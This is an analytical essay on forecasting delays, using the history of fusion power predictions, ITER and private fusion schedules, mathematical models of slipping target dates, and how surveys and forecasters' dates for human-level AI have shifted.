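The program's budget peaked in 1984, when it received less than half of what Logic III required, and by 1997 it was getting about an eighth. IFP found that after the 1980s peak, US funding stayed below even the level of Logic I, which people in the field now call "fusion never." The United States built TFTR but none of the three machines that were supposed to follow it. Workers finished another large magnetic machine at the Livermore laboratory in California, but the government mothballed it the next day and it never ran an experiment.

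### Did the plan's dates fail?

ERDA's forecast that a demonstration reactor could run by 1998 depended on a level of funding that Congress didn't provide. Critics of fusion often count 1998 as another missed date, but the absence of a reactor that year doesn't show that the forecast was wrong. If anything, the outcome matches Logic I. Carlos Paz-Soldan, who directs Columbia University's fusion research center, makes this argument about the whole field in *Why Fusion was Always 30 Years Away*, blaming funding at a "sub-critical level" for much of the delay.

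The plan was never fully funded, so the missed dates don't prove it wrong. But we also don't know whether full funding would have produced a reactor in 1998, 2010 or later. Dean, who chaired the task force behind the 1976 plan, and Paz-Soldan both have an obvious interest in the funding explanation.

The defense also doesn't help anyone who used the plan to predict when fusion power would arrive. A forecaster in 1976 might have trusted ERDA's engineers completely but seen only a 30 percent chance that Congress would fund Logic III or anything faster. That forecaster should have put the chance of a demonstration reactor by 1998 at no more than 30 percent. Anyone who uses conditional dates for planning needs to make this kind of adjustment, including for the AI Futures Project's dates, which assume that nobody deliberately slows development.

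### Were the technical problems underestimated too?

There is good evidence that money was not the only problem. US fusion budgets rose from $1.1 million in 1953 to nearly $30 million in 1958, but Spitzer's timetable still failed because the theory of plasmas was wrong. A year before Carter signed the fusion law, GAO (1979) warned Congress that similar predictions had proved overly optimistic and that it was premature to assume researchers had identified all the problems.

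TFTR is a partial test of the 1976 plan, since the government did pay for it. It produced its first plasma in 1982, only about a year late, but the plasma didn't perform as well as the designers had hoped. They had meant the machine to reach breakeven, and in 1994, when it set a record for fusion power, it released only about 0.3 units of energy for each unit put in. Europe's big tokamak, JET, had the same goal and reached about 0.63 in 1997. Dean describes these machines as having achieved conditions "approximating" breakeven, which overstates TFTR's result.

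NIF is a better test because it was generously funded throughout, mainly for nuclear weapons research. Construction was supposed to finish in 2002 and cost $2.1 billion, but it finished in 2009 and cost $4 billion. In 2004, Dean expected ignition around 2010, but it came in 2022. Most of the wait came after construction, while scientists tried to get the fuel pellets to compress as they had predicted with their models. In 2011, Steve Koonin, a senior Energy Department official, conceded that "some science discovery may be required."

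Funding and physics also affected each other. Oil prices fell by almost 70 percent between 1981 and 1986, which would have hurt fusion budgets regardless of how the machines performed. But governments had also spent hundreds of millions of dollars with little visible progress toward a power plant, and faster results might have made the budgets easier to defend. Lack of money explains why the United States never built the later machines in the plan, but not why the machines that were built fell short. A fully funded Logic III would therefore probably have been late too, though not as late as the actual program.

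### How the official date moved

The official US target dates slipped unevenly. In 1976, the target in the main case of ERDA's plan was 22 years away. The 1980 law set a target of about 2000, which was 20 years away. In 1990, a government advisory committee recommended a target of 2025, assuming the annual budget would nearly double to $620 million by 1996. Five years later, a review panel still considered 2025 reasonable for a demonstration reactor and 2040 for commercial plants if the funding came through, according to the American Institute of Physics (AIP). Funding fell instead, and in 1996 the program's advisers produced a new strategy with no date for a demonstration plant.

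The predicted date slipped by about 0.5 years per year between 1976 and 1980, by 2.5 years per year between 1980 and 1990, and not at all between 1990 and 1995. Nearly all the slippage came in the decade when Congress cut the budget. The program then withdrew its date, as the troubled weapons programs in GAO's reports did.

### Forty-five publications and a joke

*How Many Years Away is Fusion Energy?* (Takeda, Keeley and Managi, 2023) tests whether fusion is always said to be 30 years away. It collects statements from 45 publications published between 1986 and 2022. 23 of the statements estimate the time to a demonstration plant, and 26 estimate the time to a commercial one. The paper then fits lines to the number of "years away" against the year of publication.

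In straight-line fits, the wait fell by 0.25 years per calendar year for a demonstration plant and by 0.43 for a commercial one. If the predicted date stayed fixed, the wait would fall by a full year each year, so these slopes correspond to slip rates of about 0.75 and 0.57. Neither trend is statistically significant. If the wait were not changing, slopes at least this steep would occur by chance about 21 percent of the time for demonstration plants and 17 percent for commercial ones. For commercial plants, the 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published results, runs from a fall of about 1.05 years per year to a rise of about 0.19. That range includes both a predicted date that never moved and one that moved back by more than a year per year.

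Curves fitted the data better, and both were significant (p = 0.017 and 0.004). In both, the wait lengthens and then shortens, peaking at 29.2 years in 2006 for a demonstration plant and at 53 years in 2001 for a commercial plant. Takeda and colleagues conclude that the famous joke is "proven wrong, technically speaking."

The demonstration curve is easier to interpret as predicted dates:

| Year of statement | Years away, from the curve | Implied date |
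|---|---|---|
| 1992 | 19.3 | 2011 |
| 2002 | 28.3 | 2030 |
| 2012 | 27.8 | 2040 |
| 2022 | 17.8 | 2040 |

On this reading, the date slipped 19 years in the first decade, almost ten in the second and not at all in the third. That trend would be encouraging, but the first row rests on very little evidence, since only one of the 23 demonstration statements dates from before 2000, a 1989 remark that fusion was "10 or 20 years away." More data supports the later improvement, though several of the recent statements repeat the targets of private companies, which need to attract investors.

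The sample also omits the early predictions. Spitzer's plan put a prototype reactor about ten years away, and ERDA's main case put a demonstration reactor 22 years away. The curve puts the wait at about 18 years in 2022. The predicted wait has become shorter since 2006, but not clearly so over the full 70 years.

The researchers also counted quoted jokes as forecasts, reasoning that an author who repeats "always 50 years away" probably agrees with the number. About a dozen of the publications do little more than repeat a version of the joke, and one of them, a book, quotes it to dispel it. Most of these entries are in the commercial group. Fusion is 50 years away in the versions from 1996 to 2011, 40 years away in those from 2014 and 2015, and 30 years away in those from 2018 to 2021. Part of the apparent progress toward commercial fusion may therefore come from changes in the joke.

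The paper's slopes are 0.25 for demonstration plants and 0.43 for commercial ones, as its table of results shows. One sentence in the main text swaps the two values, but the next sentence gives them correctly.

Rafelski and Steinmetz (2026), in *Science of Nuclear Fusion*, plot the predicted date of success against the year of the prediction for forecasts made from 1986 to 2025. If fusion were getting closer, the points would approach the diagonal line where the two years are equal. Rafelski and Steinmetz fit straight lines to the points and conclude that a conventional magnetic reactor won't be available in the foreseeable future. This conclusion seems to contradict Takeda and colleagues, but it isn't independent evidence because the points come from earlier collections, including theirs. Much of the disagreement comes from fitting a straight line through a period in which the trend seems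 to have changed direction. Rafelski and Steinmetz also favor rival approaches to fusion, and Rafelski is an inventor on patents for some of them. They would be surprised if no other kind of fusion reactor were working by 2039.

### ITER and the private companies

The schedule for ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, has slipped about as consistently as that of any large project. ITER is supposed to produce ten times as much fusion energy as its plasma absorbs, but it won't generate electricity.

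| Year | Expected date | Years away |
|---|---|---|
| 1997, first full design | 2008 | 11 |
| 2006, start of construction on a smaller design | 2016 | 10 |
| 2018 | 2025 | 7 |
| 2024 | 2035 | 11 |
| 2025 | about 2034 | 9 |

The 2025 date was for first switching the machine on and the later dates are for completing it, so the rows don't all describe quite the same event. From 2006 to 2025, the date slipped by about 18 years, a slip rate of 0.95 years per year. If ITER is finished in 2034, it will have taken 28 years instead of the planned ten. That overrun ratio of 2.8 is close to that of OCX, the canceled GPS software. Rafelski and Steinmetz note that the project's schedule now extends to 2039.

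Each delay at ITER delays any forecast that depends on it. Becker reports that a power plant based on ITER's results couldn't operate before the 2050s, even with no further delays. Private companies are trying to avoid the wait. By 2023 there were 43 of them, with $6.2 billion in combined funding, so the shortage of money that undid the 1976 plan has eased, at least for now.

Their record on dates is short and not yet good. In late 2021 Helion, an American company, announced that it would demonstrate net electricity by 2024. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI and was then Helion's chairman, predicted in 2022 that by 2024 the company would have resolved every question needed to design a mass-producible generator. But 2024 passed without a breakthrough. Helion has a 2023 agreement to supply Microsoft with fusion power by 2028, and in May 2025 it still considered itself on track. It had missed the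 earlier milestone without moving the later one. GAO found the same in several weapons programs that had not yet updated their official dates to reflect delays.

Commonwealth Fusion Systems, which has raised over $2 billion, is building a tokamak called SPARC. It relies on the same physics as ITER, but its newer, stronger magnets allow it to be much smaller. As of May 2025, the company expected to complete SPARC in 2026, get more energy out of the plasma than it put in, and have commercial power within about ten years. Pacific Fusion, which plans to crush its fuel with huge electrical pulses, was aiming for net energy in the early 2030s.

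Alberto Loarte, head of ITER's science division, told Becker that fusion experiments usually need 10 to 15 years after starting up to get close to their best performance. Older machines took about that long. TFTR set its power record 12 years after its first plasma, JET took about 14 years, and NIF achieved ignition 13 years after it was completed. None of the companies' timelines includes such a period. If SPARC is completed in 2026 and follows the same pattern, it will approach its best results between 2036 and 2041, around the time the company hopes to be selling electricity. Computer models of plasma are much better than they were in the 1980s, which may shorten the wait. But NIF's scientists also had detailed models, and ignition came 12 years later than they expected.

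## Does "always N years away" carry information?

If fusion were always 30 years away, its predicted date would move one year later every year, a slip rate of 1. Some events with that slip rate still happen, because their expected wait stays the same until they do. So whether the slippage implies that fusion will never arrive, as people who tell the joke usually mean, depends on why the date keeps moving.

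### Turning a slip rate into an arrival date

Suppose a project expects to finish in R years and its date slips at a constant rate s. After t years, the remaining time has fallen by t because the calendar has advanced, and risen by st because of the slippage:

remaining time = R − t + st = R − (1 − s)t

This reaches zero when t = R/(1 − s).

A team that says it needs six years and has a slip rate of 0.5 will take 12. After six years it finds it has three to go, after three more it has one and a half, and so on, for a total of 12 years. At a slip rate of 1, the remaining time never shrinks, so the project never finishes. At −1, the project takes half as long as predicted.

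If the slip rate s holds from the start, the overrun ratio is 1/(1 − s). A slip rate of 1/3 gives a ratio of 1.5, 2/3 gives 3, and 0.9 gives 10. The closer s is to 1, the more a small error in measuring it changes the ratio.

The rule is exactly right for a planner who always underestimates the remaining time by the same factor. If a job will take 30 years and the planner always announces a third of the true remaining time, the planner will say 10 years at the start and five years when 15 years have passed. The announced finish has then moved from year 10 to year 20 in 15 years, a slip rate of 2/3, and the rule gives 10/(1 − 2/3) = 30 years, which is correct. Anyone who uses the rule is therefore assuming that the latest plan is too short by the same factor as the earlier ones.

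### The line for the Webb telescope

The best-known use of the rule is a joke about the James Webb Space Telescope. In June 2018, NASA moved the launch to March 30, 2021 (NASA 2018). Within days, the webcomic xkcd's *JWST Delays* plotted the official launch date over time, with the caption "Look, at least the slope is less than one." According to explain xkcd's *JWST Delays*, which reproduces the data, the points start in 1997, when the launch was planned for 2007, and follow a line with a slope of about 2/3.

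With 2.75 years left and a slip rate of 2/3, the rule gives a launch 8.3 years away, in late 2026, which is the date marked on the chart. The telescope launched on December 25, 2021 (NASA, 2021), nine months after the official date and almost five years before the date the rule gave.

After June 2018 the launch date slipped nine months in three and a half years, a slip rate of only about 0.2. One reason is that NASA had changed how it set the date. An outside review board had recommended March 2021, and the new schedule included 293 days of reserve. GAO's *James Webb Space Telescope* (2020) found that the project had used 224 of those days by October 2019. Without the reserve, the problems that used those days would have moved the official date by more than seven months.

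Engineers also had less left to discover. By August 2019 they had tested the telescope and the spacecraft separately and joined them. A plan for testing existing hardware should have proportionally smaller errors than a plan for hardware nobody has designed yet. That would make the slip rate fall as a project nears its end.

Uncertainty about when a project will finish doesn't always fall as work proceeds, though. GAO's earlier reviews of NASA projects found that problems are most likely to appear during integration and testing, which come late. Webb's planned launch moved only from 2018 to 2019 between 2011 and 2017, then jumped to 2021 within about a year. *Schedule estimation and uncertainty surrounding the cone of uncertainty* (Little, 2006) found that the range of errors in estimated duration stayed nearly the same throughout software projects at Landmark Graphics. *Nuclear construction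 lead times*, a study from the Electric Power Research Institute, found that most of the uncertainty about when a nuclear plant would be finished remained until the final phase of construction.

Extrapolating delays in a straight line has been too pessimistic about other projects too. A commenter at explain xkcd listed the dates when Berlin's new airport was expected to open. In 2006 the expected date was 2011, and by 2017 it was 2022. The date had slipped 11 years in 11 years, a slip rate of 1, so by the rule the airport would never open. It opened in October 2020, which another commenter had noted in 2018 was the official date. A commenter at NASA Watch remembered a similar chart for Hubble on an office door at Berkeley shortly before the telescope launched. The straight line put the launch much later than the advertised date, and a curve fitted to the same points never reached a launch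 at all.

These are anecdotes, and probably not typical ones. People draw such charts after a project has slipped unusually badly, and an extreme run of delays is often followed by a more ordinary one.

The rule can also predict a date that is too early. Between 2018 and January 2026, Kokotajlo's median for AGI moved earlier at a slip rate of about −5. In January 2026 the median was almost five years away. Dividing that by 1 − (−5), or 6, gives about ten months, which puts AGI in November 2026, but that month passed without AGI.

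### The line for fusion

In the fusion statements that Takeda and colleagues collected, the predicted wait for a demonstration plant was 17.8 years in 2022 and had been shrinking by about 0.25 years per year. The slip-rate rule divides 17.8 by 0.25, which puts arrival about 71 years after 2022, in 2093.

That calculation takes the 17.8 years from the paper's curved fit and the 0.25 from its straight line, which are two different descriptions of the same statements. The straight line itself puts the wait in 2022 at about 21 years. The curve falls much faster than 0.25 by then, at about 1.5 years per year. Other reasonable choices give very different dates:

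| Wait in 2022 | How it changes afterward | Years until arrival | Date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 17.8 years, from the curve | Keeps following the curve | 9 | 2031 |
| 17.8 years | Shrinks at the curve's 2022 rate, 1.5 a year | 12 | 2034 |
| 17.8 years | Shrinks at the curve's average rate for 2012–2022, 1.0 a year | 18 | 2040 |
| 17.8 years | Shrinks at the straight-line rate, 0.25 a year | 71 | 2093 |
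| 21 years, from the straight line | Shrinks at the straight-line rate | 84 | about 2105 |

The straight-line rate is very uncertain. Its 95 percent confidence interval, calculated from the published results, runs from a wait that shrinks by 0.66 years per year to one that grows by 0.15. At the favorable end, the 17.8-year wait would take 27 years to run out, and at the other end fusion would never arrive. That range isn't much use for planning, and it doesn't include the uncertainty about whether the trend is a straight line.

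The fusion statements also differ from the Webb telescope's dates in that they come from many unrelated writers with different reactors in mind, while Webb's dates were successive revisions of one official plan. Some of the slope may just reflect who happened to publish in which year.

ITER does have a single official schedule, but applying the rule to it gives an implausible answer. The scheduled time remaining fell from ten years in 2006 to nine in 2025. At that rate, one year of progress every 19 years, the last nine would take about 170 years.

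### Waiting for an atom

The slip-rate rule assumes that work accumulates and that the forecaster keeps misjudging how much is left. Neither assumption holds for a radioactive atom. An atom of promethium-145 lasts about 25 years on average, but an old one is no closer to decaying than a new one, because its *hazard rate* (the chance per unit of time that an event happens, given that it hasn't happened yet) is constant.

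If the average wait is m years, the chance that nothing has happened after t years is

P(no event by t) = e^(−t/m)

A physicist who knows that a radioactive atom's mean lifetime, m, is 25 years will forecast today that it will decay in 25 years on average, and will give the same forecast in ten years if the atom is still there. The forecast has a slip rate of 1, yet it is correct every time. The slip-rate rule implies that the atom will never decay, but it has an even chance of decaying in the next 18 years or so.

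A correct forecast can keep moving later for as long as the event hasn't happened. Suppose an event has a 1 in 30 chance of happening each year, so the expected wait is 30 years. There is a 29 in 30 chance that nothing happens this year and the expected date moves one year later, and a 1 in 30 chance that the event happens, 29 years earlier than expected. The expected change in the forecast is zero, since 29/30 × 1 equals 1/30 × 29. But a chart of the forecasts for an event that still hasn't happened shows only the one-year delays.

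For this reason, a run of postponements doesn't prove bias when the event is still pending. Repeated misses are better evidence when outcomes arrive regularly. Astral Codex Ten's *The Sigmoids Won't Save You* (2026) describes forecasts of solar power that expected growth to level off year after year, while growth continued at the same rate. The forecasts could be checked each year and kept coming in too low, so the forecasting method was at fault. The essay also describes how a team at Wharton fitted curves to METR's measurements of AI capabilities in early 2026, and the next model released beat the resulting projection.

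### When the wait itself is evidence

Physicists have measured the decay rate of promethium, but in the 1950s nobody knew a comparable rate for achieving fusion power. When the rate is unknown, waiting without success is a reason to think it is low.

Suppose a forecaster thinks a technology is equally likely to be easy, with an average wait of 10 years, or hard, with an average wait of 100. The expected wait is 55 years. Then 30 years pass without success. An easy technology had a 5 percent chance of taking that long, and a hard one had a 74 percent chance. The forecaster should now be about 94 percent sure that the technology is hard, and the expected remaining wait has grown to 94 years even though the technology hasn't become any harder.

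Sevilla and Erdil (2022), in *A time-invariant version of Laplace's rule*, derive a formula for someone who starts out knowing almost nothing about the rate. A short version begins by treating every possible rate λ as equally plausible. At rate λ, the chance of T years without an event is e^(−λT), so high rates lose plausibility quickly as the quiet years go by. After rescaling, each rate has weight Te^(−λT). Averaging the chance of another t quiet years over those weights gives

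P(no event in the next t years) = ∫₀^∞ Te^(−λT) e^(−λt) dλ = T/(T + t)

That equals one half when t = T, so the median remaining time equals the time already waited. After 20 years the median forecast is another 20, and after 40 it is another 40. The predicted date moves two years later for each year that passes. The average wait is infinite because the formula gives so much weight to extremely low rates.

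In *Fusion power's future*, the plasma physicist Turchi (2022) writes that fusion looks like a problem "where the only time scale is the elapsed time." Turchi recalls that the reactor was 10 years away when the research programs were 10 years old, 20 years away when they were 20, and 30 years away when they were 30. As of 2022, Turchi adds, a commercially viable reactor could be more than 50 years away.

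Turchi's claim differs from the usual joke, which has a slip rate of 1 instead of 2. His claim fits the documented dates fairly well for the first 40 years. In 1976, about 25 years after serious work began, the main case of ERDA's plan put a demonstration reactor 22 years away. In 1990, at about 39 years, the government's advisers put it 35 years away. The claim doesn't fit the statements from 2022, which put a demonstration plant 18 years away when the programs were about 70 years old. The comparison is loose because Turchi was talking about commercial reactors and recalling six decades of briefings.

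The formula also has well-known limits. In *Predicting future duration from present age*, Caves (2008) criticizes an identical formula that the astrophysicist J. Richard Gott applied to subjects as different as Broadway plays and the human species. Caves accepts it only when a phenomenon has no identifiable time scale of its own, whereas dogs have a typical lifespan. In 1999, he found six dogs over ten years old and offered Gott a $1,000 bet on each, at two to one in Gott's favor, that the dog would die before reaching twice its age. Gott declined, although his formula gave each dog an even chance of living that long, and by 2008 all six had died.

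Baseball gives an example closer to a long-awaited technology. In 2008 the Chicago Cubs had not won a championship since 1908, and Gott's formula gave them a 50 percent chance of going another 99 years without one. Caves calculates that the chance would be 3.5 percent if all 30 teams were equally likely to win each year. The Cubs won in 2016. One win can't settle which model was right, but the difference between the two estimates shows how much the forecast depends on whether the forecaster knows anything besides the length of the wait.

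Fusion forecasters also know that a big machine takes years to build and that past machines needed another decade or more to approach their best results, which makes a sudden arrival less likely than the formula implies. The formula is also too optimistic about young fields. A year after work starts, it gives an even chance of success within the next year. Sevilla and Erdil warn that it performs badly when there is good reason to expect a long wait and the waiting has only just begun. *Limitations of Laplace's rule of succession* criticizes the older rule that the formula adapts on similar grounds, and suggests choosing the starting probability from comparable past cases instead. The formula's answer also depends on the year in which the forecaster starts counting.

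### Planners who are too hopeful

A biased planner makes real progress but keeps underestimating how much is left. If the underestimate stays proportional to what is left, the slip rate is constant and below 1, and the slip-rate rule works.

Bias can be less regular than that. *The Cone of Uncertainty*, a chapter on software estimation, observes that many tasks stay "90% done" for a very long time, and gives the example of a project that is due next year for 15 years in a row. During those years the slip rate is 1, the same as for the atom. But if the team finishes a fifteenth of the work each year, the first announcement is wrong by a factor of 15 and the last one is correct. An outsider who sees only the announcements can't tell whether the project is stuck or about to finish.

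### How to tell them apart

The slip rate can help distinguish the three explanations. If the hazard rate is constant, a correct forecaster's estimate of the remaining time stays the same when the rate is known and grows when it isn't, but never shrinks. Webb's estimated remaining time shrank from ten years to under three between 1997 and 2018, so its planners were either seeing completed work accumulate or making a mistake. A slip rate of 1 or more is harder to interpret because all three explanations can produce one.

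Intermediate milestones are more informative. A team making progress passes them, even if late, and the delay at each one shows how far off its planning has been. If the first three stages of a project each took one and a half times as long as planned, that is a better guide to the fourth than the number of times the final date has moved. Fusion has passed important milestones, including ignition in 2022. This is good evidence that fusion research is not like waiting for an atom to decay, because an atom passes no milestones before it decays. But these milestones don't show how much work remains, since nobody knows how hard the later ones are.

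Stated probabilities help because a date alone doesn't show how confident the forecaster was. In October 2019, NASA's own analysis gave Webb a 12 percent chance of launching by March 2021 and a 70 percent chance by July, according to GAO. The official date stayed at March anyway. It would be unfair to count the missed March date as a failed prediction by the analysts, since they had expected the miss. Missing July is weak evidence against them, because they had given a 30 percent chance of a later launch, and the pandemic then added a delay they could hardly have foreseen.

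High stated confidence makes bias much easier to detect. A well-calibrated planner who gives a 90 percent chance of finishing within two years, and the same chance again if that deadline passes, would miss both deadlines only about 1 percent of the time. This calculation requires that the two periods don't overlap. Ten people who say "within 20 years" in ten consecutive years are mostly predicting the same stretch of time, so ten misses are closer to one piece of evidence than to ten.

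We can also ask how surprising the wait has been. Fusion researchers have been working for about 70 years. If the hazard rate had been constant with an average wait of 30 years, the chance of getting this far without success would be

e^(−70/30) ≈ 0.10

If "30 years" meant the average wait, the chance of a wait this long is 10 percent. If it meant the median, the chance is about 20 percent. It falls to 3 percent if the average wait is 20 years, and to about 0.1 percent if the average is 10 years, roughly what Spitzer had in mind for a prototype. So the long wait is strong evidence against the earliest promises but only mild evidence against the joke's 30 years.

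Even the 10 percent overstates the case somewhat, because people tell this joke about the technologies that have taken longest. Suppose forecasters in ten fields had each correctly estimated an average wait of 30 years. There is about a 64 percent chance that at least one field would still not have succeeded after 70 years, and people would tell the joke about that field.

### The forecasters and the technology

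When a technology's difficulty is unknown, repeating the same number of years is usually a mistake, because it means the forecaster hasn't learned from the delay. Someone who said in 1970 that fusion power was 30 years away, and said so again in 2000, needed a reason why three decades without a reactor hadn't made the outlook worse. Better experimental results could be that reason if they offset the bad news from the delay.

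The pattern is weaker evidence about the technology. A long wait makes it more likely that the problem is hard, but it can't establish that the problem is insoluble, and it gives only a rough idea of how long is left. Turchi points out that people once made the same joke about electric rocket propulsion, also with 30 years, and hundreds of spacecraft now use it. Turchi partly credits frequent tests with a short turnaround, which gave engineers a measure of progress other than years spent trying. Fusion machines have mostly been too large and expensive to test that way, but Turchi, who works at a fusion company, hopes smaller ones will change that.

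## How have the predicted dates for human-level AI moved?

The best-known early forecasts of human-level AI were much too optimistic. In 1965 Herbert Simon, one of the founders of AI research, expected machines to be capable "within twenty years, of doing any work a man can do." In 1967 Marvin Minsky, who co-founded MIT's AI laboratory, expected researchers to have largely solved the problem within a generation. By 1970 he expected this to take three to eight more years. His forecast became less accurate over those three years. If a generation is 30 years, his date moved from 1997 to 1978 at the latest, a slip rate of about −6.

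The *Archive of Incorrect AI Predictions* (2026) lists only forecasts that have failed or haven't come due, so it can't show how common this optimism was. Most respondents to a survey that Donald Michie published in 1973 expected something like human-level AI to take at least 50 years, according to *Forecasting Transformative AI* (2019). They were right that it would not arrive before 2023.

### Ninety-five public predictions

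*How We're Predicting AI—or Failing To* (Armstrong and Sotala, 2012) uses a larger collection of 257 predictions about AI, which two researchers found by searching the literature back to 1950. Of these, 95 gave some kind of date for human-level AI. Armstrong reduced each of the 95 to a single year, using the year with a 50 percent chance if the predictor gave one and the midpoint if the predictor gave a range.

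Of the 95 predictions Armstrong and Sotala studied, 34 put human-level AI between 16 and 25 years away. The share was 34 percent among those they classed as experts and 39 percent among the rest. The 15 predictions that had already failed clustered around the same range. Armstrong and Sotala concluded that the experts had shown no sign of useful expertise. They also tested the theory that people predict AI will arrive just in time to save them from death, and rejected it because only 12 of 55 predictions fell within five years of the predictor's expected death.

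Only a third of the predictions fit the saying that AI is "always 20 years away," and some of that clustering may come from Armstrong's method. If he read a prediction of AI "within 40 years" as a range, the midpoint was 20 years. AI Impacts' *MIRI AI Predictions Dataset*, a later reanalysis, points out that this approach could place "about 100 years" and "within about 100 years" 50 years apart, though the speakers probably meant much the same thing.

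The comparison between experts and non-experts in Armstrong and Sotala (2012) was a mistake. Grace (2016), in *Error in Armstrong and Sotala 2012*, found that the study's spreadsheet had no column for expertise. The study had used a column that recorded how each person arrived at a prediction, where "expert authority" was one possible entry. The inventor Ray Kurzweil and the roboticist Rodney Brooks each appeared in both groups. Sotala (2016), in a post with the same title, acknowledged the error and credited its discovery to the data being public.

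Armstrong then counted the predictions again by occupation. Among people working specifically on AGI, 54 percent of predictions fell 10 to 25 years ahead, compared with 27 percent for other AI researchers and 13 percent for people who were neither AI researchers nor futurists. Each group made few predictions, but the old joke seems to describe AGI enthusiasts better than the AI field as a whole.

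AI Impacts also removed duplicates, survey results and some badly collected entries, and added a few predictions, leaving 65. Predictions from before and after 2000 gave similar waits, so the slip rate across the whole collection was close to 1. However, most of the predictions were made within a 20-year span, which leaves little time for a trend to appear. The six oldest, all from before 1980, were more optimistic than the rest. Each put AI less than 30 years away, and the chance of all six falling below the collection's median by luck is 1.6 percent.

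In the same reanalysis, survey respondents gave dates roughly a decade later than similar groups did in public statements, probably because people with startling forecasts are more likely to publish them.

### Surveys of AI researchers

Surveys avoid part of that problem because the organizers choose whom to ask. The main ones give these dates for a 50 percent chance of "high-level machine intelligence":

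| Survey | Answers | What the machines must be able to do | Median date |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2012–13 | 170 | Most human professions, at least as well as a typical human | 2040 |
| 2016 | 352 | Every task, better and more cheaply than human workers | 2061 |
| 2022 | About 700 | Same as 2016 | 2060 |
| 2023 | 2,778, of whom 1,714 answered this question | Same as 2016 | 2047 |

The predicted date moved 21 years later between the first survey, *Future Progress in Artificial Intelligence* (Müller and Bostrom, 2016), and the next, *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017). The surveys were conducted about three and a half years apart, which gives a slip rate of 6 years per year. But the later question set a much higher bar, and the respondents were different. *Expert and Non-Expert Opinion about Technological Unemployment* (2017) reports that 72 of the 170 people who answered the first survey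 had attended a conference on AGI, and only 29 were among the field's 100 most cited authors. The later survey was sent to everyone who had published at two leading machine learning conferences, and 21 percent replied. The 21-year shift is therefore almost no evidence of whether AI researchers had become more pessimistic.

For the same question, the predicted date moved only one year earlier between 2016 and 2022. That is a slip rate of about −0.2, so the expected wait shrank by slightly more than the time that passed. Another team's 2019 survey gave a date of 2060. The same team resurveyed some people who had answered in 2016, and the group's combined date had moved from 2062 to 2076, according to *Forecasting AI Progress* (2022). That is a slip rate of about 4, but the group was so small that the change wasn't statistically significant.

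Then the predicted date moved 13 years earlier between the 2022 and 2023 surveys. The surveys were 14 months apart, according to AI Impacts, so the slip rate was about −11. Grace, Stewart and colleagues (2024) expanded the 2023 survey from two conferences to six publication venues, but found in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* that this had little effect on the answers. Projecting the shift forward with the slip-rate rule would have given 2025 as the date when machines outperform people at everything.

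The wording of the question changed the predicted date even more than the year of the survey did. Grace and colleagues asked some respondents when machines would be able to do every *occupation* better and more cheaply than people, instead of every *task*. The two milestones sound nearly identical, but the occupation question gave 2116, 69 years later than the task question's 2047. The occupation date had also moved much faster, from 2164 the year before, a slip rate of about −41. On the task question, respondents who named a year for a given probability put the 50% point 17 years away, while those who gave a probability for a given year put it 34 years away. The organizers used both formats in both years and averaged them, so the 13-year shift isn't a product of the wording. But anyone who compares 2047 with a date from a differently worded survey could be off by decades.

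The same respondents changed their dates for specific tasks much less. On 32 tasks that appeared in both surveys, such as folding laundry, the average date moved only one year earlier, and 11 of the dates moved later. A date only ten years away has less room to move, though, so this difference doesn't necessarily mean that the 13-year jump was a change of mood. The year by which respondents saw a 10 percent chance of high-level machine intelligence moved only from 2029 to 2027, but that cut the wait from seven years to four. The wait for a 50 percent chance fell from 38 years to 24, so both waits shrank by roughly 40 percent.

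The 2047 figure is now three years old. In July 2025, Grace wrote in a reply to AlexChalk's *AI Researcher Surveys with Similar Results to Katja Grace, 2024?* (2025) that results from a 2024 survey should be out soon. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Dean and Lifland, 2025) collected answers from 421 people between November 2024 and January 2025. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports that half of these respondents expected high-level machine intelligence by 2030, and describes them as roughly junior AI professionals of a kind common in the AI safety community. Their earlier date may be due more to who took part than to what had happened since 2023.

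### The 2026 expert panel and the forecasting sites

The most recent large panel gave a later date than the 2023 survey did. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports that in April and May 2026, the experts' median date for AGI was 2050. The median for superforecasters, people with excellent records on shorter-range questions, was 2047. AGI here means a commercial system that outperforms a 90th-percentile professional on at least 90 percent of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of human labor.

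Those medians apply only if AGI arrives before 2100, which the median expert thought 80 percent likely. The overall chance therefore reaches 50 percent when the conditional chance reaches 62.5 percent, since 0.8 × 0.625 = 0.5. The experts gave conditional chances of 50 percent by 2050 and 75 percent by 2065, and halfway between those dates is about 2057. This estimate is rough because it treats the panel's medians as one person's forecast.

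The panel's 2057 and the 2023 survey's 2047 shouldn't be used to calculate a slip rate (it would be about 4), because the people and the definition are different. The panelists were also predicting the year in which more than half of the panel would *agree* that AGI existed, which could come some time after AGI itself.

Superforecasters' predictions do seem to have moved earlier. In a previous tournament run by the same institute, their median estimate of the chance of AGI by 2050 was 21 percent, according to Convergence Analysis. The 2026 figures imply about 40 percent by 2047 (half of 80 percent). But the earlier tournament asked when the philosopher Nick Bostrom would believe AGI existed, so these two figures also use different definitions of AGI.

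On Metaculus, a website that combines forecasts from thousands of users, the median date for AGI moved from 2041 in February 2023 to 2031 in February 2024, a slip rate of −10. *Futures of Intelligence* (2026) reports that the median was July 2033 in February 2026. If the 2024 and 2026 figures are for the same question, the date slipped slightly more than one year per year after 2024, and the expected wait stopped shrinking. The median for an easier milestone, "weakly general AI," was February 2028.

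### How one wrong number moved Cotra's forecast

Surveys rarely show why a date moved. Ajeya Cotra's 2020 biological anchors forecast is more useful because it was a calculation, so other people could check each part. Cotra estimated how much computation it would take to train AGI, using comparisons such as the computing done by a human brain. She also projected the growth of *effective compute*, which is the computing power available for training multiplied by improvements in how efficiently software uses it. The forecast date was when effective compute would reach the amount needed to train AGI.

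Critics mostly attacked Cotra's estimate of how much computing human-level AI would require. One of her comparisons used all the computing done by animal brains in evolutionary history. But Astral Codex Ten found that the highest and lowest comparisons roughly canceled out, and that keeping only the most plausible one barely changed the result.

The error was in the growth rate. Cotra expected effective compute to grow about 3.6-fold per year, but it grew about 10.7-fold. As a rough illustration, suppose AGI needs a trillion times the effective compute of 2020. Reaching that takes 22 years at 3.6-fold per year and 12 years at 10.7-fold, so the date moves from 2042 to 2032.

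Most of the difference came from software efficiency. Cotra expected it to improve by about 30 percent per year, but it improved by about 200 percent. Cotra had said at the time that this was the least researched part of the model. The estimate relied mainly on one paper about image recognition, an easy problem on which researchers had already made the simple improvements. Cotra then assumed progress toward AGI would be even slower.

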